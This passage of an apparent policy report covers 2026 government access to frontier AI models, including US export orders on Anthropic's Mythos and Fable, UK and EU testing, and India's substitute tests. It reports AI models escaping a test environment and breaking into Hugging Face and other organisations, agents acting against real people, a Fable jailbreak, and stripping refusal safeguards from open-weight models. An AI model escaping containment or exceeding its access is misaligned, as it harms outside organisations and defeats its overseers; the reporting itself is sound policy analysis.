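A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose Opus 4.7 examines a payment program and reports no serious flaws. The program may be sound, or it may contain ten flaws that the model cannot recognise, and the report would look the same in both cases. Repeating the test reduces the role of luck but does not make the model more capable. A clean result therefore puts no upper limit on what a stronger model would find.

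Testing systems one at a time can also miss attacks that combine small weaknesses in several of them. Kazim Rizvi, founder of the Indian policy group The Dialogue, told ThePrint that a model like Mythos could combine "mediocre flaws" in Aadhaar and in the network through which Indians share financial records between institutions, without needing one catastrophic flaw in Aadhaar. Rizvi had not tested this, but the British simulation suggests that Mythos most clearly outperformed earlier models at linking many steps. Testers using a weaker model could therefore find every flaw and still rate each one as minor.

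CERT-In could have measured how much its substitutes missed. Anthropic had published details of some flaws that Mythos found, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, another operating system. Testers could give a weaker model the old, unrepaired code and count how many of these flaws it found without hints. If it found three out of ten, they should put little trust in a clean result for Aadhaar. The method is imperfect, since a model trained after publication may have memorized the answers, and operating systems differ from banking software. Officials would still learn more from it than from an unexplained percentage. It is not known whether CERT-In tried it.

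Open-weight models would make India's testing more independent, though not necessarily stronger. CERT-In could run one on its own machines, which would keep sensitive code in-house, and could continue using it whatever the US government or the developer decided. CERT-In could also remove the kind of safeguards that make commercial models refuse to attack systems. Using several unrelated models would help too, because each is likely to miss different flaws. If two of them keep finding the same flaws, testers have probably found most of what models of that strength can find, but there may be others that neither model can detect.

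The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 ranked between Opus 4.6 and the April version of Mythos in the British simulation. It needs substantial hardware, and Indian officials might hesitate to use a Chinese model on the identity system's code, even on offline machines. But criminals can download open-weight models too, so testing with one shows how well a system would withstand tools that attackers already have. That was arguably more urgent for India than the threat from Mythos, which only vetted organisations were supposed to have. Unauthorised users nevertheless reached Mythos through an outside vendor on the day it was announced, according to a Bloomberg report cited by ThePrint.

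### Who in India got Mythos, and when

The government sought access to Mythos from both Anthropic and the US administration. Officials said they would focus on critical infrastructure and would not lobby for individual companies, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). They specifically requested access for CERT-In. By early June, the talks with Washington had lasted nearly two months.

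Some Indian organisations joined Project Glasswing when Anthropic expanded it on 2 June. The next day, senior officials said that there were fewer than ten, working in cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance. The large IT services companies were not among them, even though Nasscom had argued that businesses worldwide depend on their code. *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the news agency PTI carried by Rediff, says that the group included government agencies, but its sources named none. The officials whom MyInd cites were more tentative, saying that selected public bodies would receive a preview and that CERT-In might be one of them.

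Later statements make it unlikely that CERT-In was given access. In June the RBI's deputy governor, Swaminathan J, still spoke of deciding how to use the model "once this opportunity opens up". In July Krishnan said twice that the government was negotiating for access, and the second time he called US export restrictions an obstacle. The US export order in June may explain why these statements differ from what sources said that month, if it stopped Indian agencies from using access that Anthropic had already granted. Or the sources may have counted state-owned companies as government bodies. The evidence so far suggests that a few organisations were given access in June, but no Indian public body is known to have used the model by mid-July.

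Britain published its own test results on the sixth day after Anthropic's announcement. On 3 November, 210 days after the announcement, Indian IT ministry sources said that CERT-In had gained access to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The sources said that "the cure should not be worse than the problem", so the agency planned to begin with small experiments.

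Regulation Asia (2026) reported on 1 May that India had barred its banks from using Mythos, and called the guidance "pre-emptive". The first Indian organisations joined the programme a month later, so no Indian bank had the model to stop using. Manikandan and Gopakumar report for Reuters that the RBI was then drafting rules for banks that wanted to work with AI developers. Most probably the authorities wanted banks to wait until those rules and the terms of access were settled, which would be consistent with India's effort to obtain the model. If there was a general ban, it does not seem to have lasted, because by June officials were listing banking among the sectors with access.

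### The AI Safety Institute's absence

India's AI Safety Institute seems to have played no part in the response. Accounts mention the finance and IT ministries, the RBI, CERT-In, a panel under the chairman of the State Bank of India and the agency that protects critical infrastructure, but not the institute. In ThePrint's article, Rizvi was still recommending that the government's new AI governance bodies formally assess what Mythos meant for the country.

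The institute's design partly explains this. The government announced it in January 2025 as a small central hub that coordinates research at universities and other partners. It is meant to develop safety tools and standards suited to India's languages and social conditions, and it has no regulatory powers. Its projects typically concern biased systems, deepfakes and privacy. The institute belongs to the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. When the cabinet approved the mission in 2024, it gave this part 20.46 crore rupees (about $2.5 million) over five years, some 0.2 per cent of the mission's total budget. Britain initially committed about fifty times as much to its own institute.

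Putting CERT-In in charge of checking Indian systems made sense because it already handled incidents and had legal powers over the organisations involved. A testing institute could have added to this work by measuring the substitutes against known flaws and telling ministers how far to trust a clean result. A record of good evaluations might also have given Anthropic a reason to grant access earlier, as British expertise apparently did. An office that mainly coordinates university projects would have struggled to do either at a few days' notice.

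### The demand for hosting in India

After the April meeting, Indian officials also pressed for Anthropic's Claude models to run on servers in India. According to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*, which draws on a report by Moneycontrol, they argued that banks, telecoms companies and operators of critical infrastructure should not depend on AI under foreign jurisdiction, because of the risks to legal compliance and national security. Anthropic had given no assurance that it would agree.

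The officials had good reasons to worry about confidentiality. To find flaws in a payment system, a model must read its code, and the resulting list of flaws would be very useful to an attacker. An executive at a financial technology firm told Kawale and Panda that companies worried about exposing their internal systems this way. There is also a legal obstacle. Since 2018 the RBI has required payment companies to store their transaction data in India, and Manikandan and Gopakumar report that the RBI would insist on compliance when AI models analyse Indian customers' data.

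OpenAI has let customers store data in India since May 2025, but its models still process that data on servers abroad, and the officials wanted the processing done in India too. This requirement may matter less for a security test, because engineers can often examine a program's code using invented transactions instead of real customer records. The storage rule would then be a smaller obstacle, though the code would still leave the country.

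Local hosting would do little about the threat that prompted the demand. An attacker with a similar model could probe UPI from anywhere, whether or not a copy of Claude ran in Mumbai. Banks would still find it hard to install patches while keeping their services running. Each additional site holding a restricted model would also give Anthropic another place to protect from theft. Local servers would not put the model under Indian control, because Anthropic, as an American company, must obey US export law wherever its machines are.

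## How the United States and a developer withdrew access in June and September 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from its two newest models. One was Claude Mythos 5, the successor to the April preview, which only members of Project Glasswing could use. The other was Claude Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model, which had been on sale to the public for barely a week. By that night Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. In September it released another Mythos model without first giving it to the British testers who had examined the earlier ones.

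### How access to a model became an export

US export rules mostly rely on published lists of controlled goods. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers them, can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter Anthropic received required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to models and to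 providing access to them.

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, US law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access, including some who had helped create the models.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the rules extend this far. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, which BIS has traditionally understood as handing over something like source code. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's code or parameters. For much the same reason, BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The regulation Lutnick cited also concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia,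 China and Venezuela, whereas the order covered every foreign country.

The Commerce Department's best reply is probably that access would gradually give away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned of this. The reply is unconvincing, according to the essay, because engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rules do not count supplying finished software as a deemed export.

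The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The speed of the decision probably worried foreign governments more than its legal basis. One department had cut off access with a single letter, without a public rule or any warning. Yasmine Abdillahi writes for the Atlantic Council that African governments read about it in the news the following Monday.

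### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*, and could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time. An account with an American billing address may belong to a French citizen, or to a company with staff in a dozen countries. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers and kept its other models running.

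Anthropic gave its account the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, but had received only verbal evidence of one. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that American officials, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but Lutnick's letter contained no evidence against its account.

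An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, whereas Anthropic had referred to Fable. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) later identified the company as Amazon.

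Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* records two rival explanations for the order. Some people blamed Anthropic's decision to share a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. Others saw the order as a continuation of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. The jailbreak explanation has the best support because both sides gave it, but it does not explain why the order divided users by nationality, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The wording of the order better fits an attempt to keep foreign users out while US agencies repaired their systems.

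### Who kept the preview and what ENISA lost

The letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview, the April version, which about 200 organisations had received. Constantin reports that Cisco and Dragos, an industrial-security firm, confirmed they still had it. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how the company was deciding individual cases. The preview most likely stayed available because the Commerce Department had not listed it, even though its ability to find flaws had caused the alarm in April.

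An official at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have active access to the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The EU still had to set up a secure way to use it. Because of the order, ENISA therefore lost a promised place in the programme before it could run any tests, which was a smaller loss than some headlines implied. Anthropic told the agency on a Friday, apparently the day of the order.

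ENISA and Anthropic had arranged a meeting before the order, and they still held it on 18 June. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that their talks had turned to how ENISA could use the model securely without Anthropic breaking American rules. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, which ENISA did not get.

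It is less clear how the June order affected the British institute. The order covered foreign governments as well as companies, so as written it applied to the institute's testers, who had just helped Anthropic check Fable's safeguards.

### A return in stages

Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, two weeks after the administration had barred all foreigners from access. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, or to let its own foreign staff use it. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the company's work with the government, and kept the right to change the list "at any time".

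The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Techzine, or on 1 July, according to Abdillahi. Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide again. Abdillahi writes that access returned for everyone at once, which is true of Fable, but Techzine reports that Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. India's IT ministry was still describing US export restrictions as an obstacle in mid-July, which fits Techzine's account.

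IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links to a report that Anthropic settled the matter by tightening its safeguards and offering more early access to future models to the US government, which had ordered the shutdown. Foreign customers got no assurance against another shutdown.

The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then planned to release in stages. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that such restrictions would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC report that the companies would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners. A White House official replied that the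 government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. After what had happened to Anthropic, though, a developer would hesitate to decline.

### Mythos 5.1 and the request to wait

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The following week the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to the British institute before release, though it had given it to comparable American organisations. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration.

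Anthropic gave reporters no explanation. In its launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The wording suggests that the government had some influence over access, though Anthropic did not attribute the restriction to it.

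The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the institute still worked closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. Astra came out on 3 September, and OpenAI rates the model's cyber capability as "critical". The exclusion looked like Anthropic's own choice because another American company had let the institute test a similarly sensitive model within a few days of it.

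Later in September, the decision to withhold access began to look more like the US government's. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep these models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) repeats a senior official's explanation that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. An official had given much the same reason in June.

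If the policy did cover every new model, Anthropic was probably following it when it withheld Mythos 5.1. The test of Astra may still be consistent with this, because the White House had asked companies to let American testers go first, and a model could then reach Britain before launch only if it cleared American review early enough. The companies have not published the dates that would show whether timing explains the difference.

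Problems at the institute may also have contributed. Over the summer it had paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. It resumed most of its work only at the end of September, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. Anthropic might have hesitated to share a powerful hacking model in those weeks. This is speculation, however, and the pause did not stop OpenAI from sharing Astra.

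On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. American developers could again give the institute early access without going against the administration's wishes, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

### The skill to test and the right to test

The British institute, AISI, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It received an initial £100 million and has more than 100 technical staff. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

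But the institute can test only the models that developers agree to share. It has no legal power to make them hand over a model or postpone a release. Its skill seemed to be enough in April because Anthropic was willing to share the preview and the US government did not stop it. By September the institute had more experience but still lost access to Mythos 5.1. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, predicted that this would continue and called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

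A right to test models is also of limited use without the skill to test them. ENISA had been offered the model before the June order but could not start using it right away because the EU first needed a secure way to do so. A government with a strong law but no testers would have a similar problem with every model it received.

The American institute also works through voluntary agreements, so it has no formal right to test either. But it belongs to the department that sent the June letter, and a developer that refused it would have to consider what the department might do next. Other countries benefit from the institute's work only if it publishes the results, and Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* reports doubts about whether it will be able to keep publishing them. If it cannot, independent British tests will matter more to governments that have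 no testers of their own.

### Evidence of restored access in December

On 2 December Britain's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), draws on the institute's testing of frontier models before their release. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that one of these models was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The institute had therefore regained early access to Anthropic's most sensitive line of models, in a form suited to serious testing.

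In September, The Next Web suggested judging the Mythos 5.1 decision by what happened at the next launch. The White House's request over Opus 5.5 suggested the policy would last, but the case of Mythos 5.2 suggests it did change in October. The institute also tested a newer model under the code name Derwent without revealing its developer, so Mythos 5.2 was probably not an isolated exception.

Access still requires permission from the developer and, in practice, from the US government. The administration changed its position twice within a few weeks and could do so again. A test of Mythos 5.2 also does not show what the institute would have found if it had tested Mythos 5.1 before its partners began using it.

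### The security case and the proposed remedies

The American case for the June order is that US agencies needed time to make repairs. If users could trick a public model into finding serious flaws, foreign intelligence services could use it against those agencies first. A few weeks without the model would give the agencies some of that time, and advance warning of the order might have prompted attackers to look for the jailbreak. Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it withheld Mythos in April, and it agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases.

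Even so, the order was much broader than this purpose required. It shut out defenders in allied countries, who run much the same software as American agencies and needed to find the same flaws. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do what the jailbroken model did, the order also gained very little time. The Commerce Department could make exceptions for named organisations, as the list of 26 June shows, and it could have made them from the start for a few foreign testing bodies.

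The case for making British testers wait is weaker. An extra team of experts improves the chance of finding a jailbreak before the public does, and the testers were not customers who might misuse a model. Each additional copy carries some risk of theft or accident, as the institute's own incident that summer suggests. Letting American testers start a few days earlier would do little harm, provided the developer did not launch the model as soon as they finished.

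Congress could deal with some of these problems by passing a statute that sets out what evidence an order needs, how a company can appeal and which allied testers keep access. Froman points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves the government to improvise with export controls. A statute could give foreign governments some predictability, but the United States would still decide which countries were allies.

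Britain could also act on its own. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. If Parliament made testing a condition of sale in Britain, developers would have a strong reason to submit models like Opus 5.5. Such a law would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, which was not available to British customers. If an American order forbade what British law required, a developer would have to break one or the other, or leave the British market. The institute is not asking for such powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published a day after the Telegraph's report, AISI proposed to develop good practice with the industry and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

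Contracts that guarantee continuity would help customers more than testers. No contract with Anthropic could have overridden Lutnick's letter, and suppliers can usually avoid liability when the law forbids them to deliver. A customer could still negotiate for as much notice as possible, a refund and the right to fall back on an older version. The right to fall back would have been useful in June, when Anthropic's other models kept working. A hospital that had already tested its software with one of them could have switched to it the same evening.

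Domestic models would offer firmer protection against a sudden cut-off, but they have serious drawbacks. Froman writes that countries outside the United States can either build on models they might lose at any time or use domestic and open-weight ones, largely Chinese, that are a step behind. Abdillahi estimates that Africa would need five to ten years to build its own capacity, and warns that switching to Chinese suppliers would replace one foreign dependence with another. Abdillahi favours joint negotiation through the African Union because it could begin while decisions about access are still being made.

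Abdillahi also draws a parallel with the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and its companies sold weakened products abroad. Open-source alternatives, European pressure and commercial demand led the United States to relax those controls. Open-weight models could undermine controls on AI in the same way, but only if they remained nearly as capable as the best closed models.

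Domestic models also cannot replace the right to test foreign ones, because tests on a weaker model, like India's substitute tests, do not show what a stronger one could do. The European Commission and ENISA are preparing a blueprint for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The platform would remove the practical obstacle that was delaying ENISA before the June order, but the US government could still block the next model's export.

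## The European Union's legal right to information about foreign models

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law, the AI Act, that lets it demand documents about a model and access to the model itself. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, the rules bind any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most leading developers are foreign, and they have reason to comply because they want to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, however, the EU could not yet enforce these rules, and it was unclear whether they covered a model that was not on sale.

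### What the AI Office can demand

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training material. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". They must test these models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers.

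For a year the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate, but its powers to compel them took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The strongest power is in Article 93, which lets the Commission make a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or recall it (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026).

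Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, specifies what access the Commission can ask for. This includes a model's weights, its source code, the machines that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the testers' activity, so that the developer cannot learn what they were looking for. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The British and American institutes have no comparable rights.

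The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which took effect on 27 July, left these powers intact. It postponed the rules for many "high-risk" AI systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems built by the maker of the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. The AI Office therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the models behind it, which adds to its work.

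### What the Code of Practice makes developers report

The Act sets no time limit for "without undue delay", but the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets deadlines. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI signed, but Meta did not. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements and, according to Christoph, can expect more requests for information.

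Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that this report describes the model, the risks the company found and what the company did about them. A company that knows or reasonably suspects that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure must report this within two days of becoming aware of it. For other serious incidents, companies may have up to 15 days. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Incident reports cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

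The deadline for the Model Report depends on the date of sale, not on when the developer discovers a dangerous ability. A company that keeps a model in its laboratory, or shares it only with partners abroad, might therefore never have to send one.

### Was Mythos on the European market?

The Act defines placing a model on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time. According to The Decoder, Laura Caroli, an independent researcher who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview on the market. The law firm CMS reached a similar view in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. The firm had little doubt that Mythos posed systemic risk as the Act defines it, but thought Anthropic could probably rely on an exemption for research and testing before launch.

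There were also arguments that the Act applied. EU guidelines treat a developer's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. CMS also pointed out that the Act covers some AI systems whose output is used in the EU, though it was unclear whether an attack on European computers by a model unavailable in Europe would count. Neither argument fits Project Glasswing well, because its members were mostly using the model to repair their own software. A stronger argument would have been that Anthropic had arguably supplied the preview on the EU market if its American partners' engineers used it in Europe. Some partners have engineers there, but it is not known whether they used it.

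Anthropic's position weakened over the summer. In June it admitted organisations in continental Europe to the programme, and in July it resumed selling Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos 5, to the public worldwide. By August the Commission could plausibly have demanded access to the model behind both products.

In April the Commission relied on the Code instead. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that signatories had to deal with risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). That requirement gave officials a reason to question Anthropic about Mythos but did not give them the right to test it.

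### Five months of requests

Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times by 11 May, but the Commission still had no access to the model. The meetings covered what the model could do, what it meant for European cybersecurity and how Project Glasswing would work, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing, citing short notice, and 30 members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission calling for access.

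Regnier then said that once the new powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In late May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate. Within days Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, but the American export order in June delayed the arrangement. On 10 September, 156 days after the announcement of Mythos, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5.

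The threat of enforcement may have helped, but Anthropic made its offer two months before the Commission could compel it, and the American export order accounts for much of the later delay. The Commission has not said whether the threat mattered, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. While the export order was in force, a European fine might have given Anthropic a reason to ask Washington for a licence, but Washington could still have refused.

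Less is known about what the AI Office itself received. The Commission confirmed that ENISA has access to Mythos, but ENISA does not enforce the AI Act. Nobody has said which configuration of the model ENISA is testing, so it is unclear how strict that configuration's safeguards are. It is also not known whether Anthropic sent the AI Office a Model Report on Mythos.

### OpenAI's quicker offer

OpenAI, meanwhile, was offering GPT-5.5 Cyber to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses. The offer, public by 11 May, included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. George Osborne, the company's head of government relations, said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make the offer while its main rival was refusing access. But its model had roughly matched Mythos in British tests, so European officials could use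 it to study the same kind of danger four months before ENISA could test Mythos.

The difference was larger in September, when ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, while Mythos had taken five months. The same EU law applied to both companies, so it cannot explain the difference. The White House had opposed wider access to Mythos, and Anthropic may also have doubted the Europeans' ability to test it. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic perhaps wanted only the best outside testers, and called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the British institute.

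### The first formal requests

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 31 July a Commission official said that both developers had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. This is the best evidence so far that the EU's arrangements give it early warning of dangers, but it is limited because the official did not say how early the companies reported or how much they disclosed.

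The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the summer's incidents. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews. Officials asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

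Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a strict reading, a developer would have no obligations to the AI Office over an unreleased model that escaped from a test. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before launch. The Commission's case is stronger for one of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had already released it. If the strict reading prevails, the EU could learn of some dangers only when a developer chooses to disclose them.

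### Thirty-six people and outside experts

The AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The British institute has about three times as many technical staff. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

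Outside experts can fill part of the gap. A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists advises the AI Office, which has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. For an evaluation, the Commission can appoint panel members directly, choose experts from a standing list or hire contractors through public procurement. It must weigh any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement protects the experts' independence but may exclude some of the most experienced people, since much of the testing of frontier models is done for developers. In Christoph's view, the pool of qualified evaluators was already small.

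Thirty-six people at the AI Office can send questions to 30 companies much more easily than they can check the answers. A developer might submit hundreds of pages arguing that a model cannot help someone attack a power grid. To test that claim, the AI Office would need a simulated grid, people who know how to attack it and several weeks of access to the model. It can order the developer to provide access, but it has to find the simulated grid and the experts itself.

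### Can smaller countries copy the law?

EU rules often spread abroad, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Companies may follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere because one set of procedures is cheaper than several, and other legislatures borrow the text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might indicate the norms that frontier developers worldwide will be expected to meet. If the Code leads a company to test a model more thoroughly or strengthen its safeguards, users in Ghana benefit as much as users in Germany. But Ghana's officials would not necessarily learn what the tests found.

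A country that copies the Act's powers to get this information may gain little from them. Suppose a developer has worldwide turnover of $20 billion and earns $5 million a year in a small country that adopts the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover. The fine could reach $600 million, or 120 years of local sales. The company would leave rather than pay, and the threat of its departure would worry local businesses that depend on its models. The government would also need people to read the documents, and even the EU, which has far more money, struggles to find enough of them. A copied law also wouldn't cover a model that the developer never offered in the country, which was the EU's own difficulty with Mythos.

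The US government may also apply pressure. It increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade issue, according to The Next Web. A country that relies on American aid or export markets would find this pressure harder to resist than the EU does.

The objection is strongest against laws that demand new work from developers. A small country could instead ask for a copy of the Model Report and incident reports that a company has already sent to Brussels. This would take the company little extra work, so it would have less reason to leave or refuse, although it might still worry about leaks. Even two or three trained officials could then warn a central bank or a hospital about a risk the developer had identified, but they would have to take most of the report on trust.

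Governments could also ask the European Commission for information directly. Article 78 allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential information with foreign regulators if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. They are not required to share it, and any sharing must comply with relevant trade agreements. Small states could negotiate such an arrangement together, perhaps through the African Union, and pool the secure systems and staff needed to receive the information. Without an arrangement, they can still read what the Act makes public, such as the summaries of training material, but these reveal little about what a model can do.

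## How Indonesia and Malaysia acted first on Grok

A government can discover some dangers without the documents or access that the AI Act provides for. In January 2026, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, because people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. Neither country hosts a frontier developer or had special access to the model, yet both acted before Britain or the European Union opened a formal investigation.

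### What anyone could see by early January

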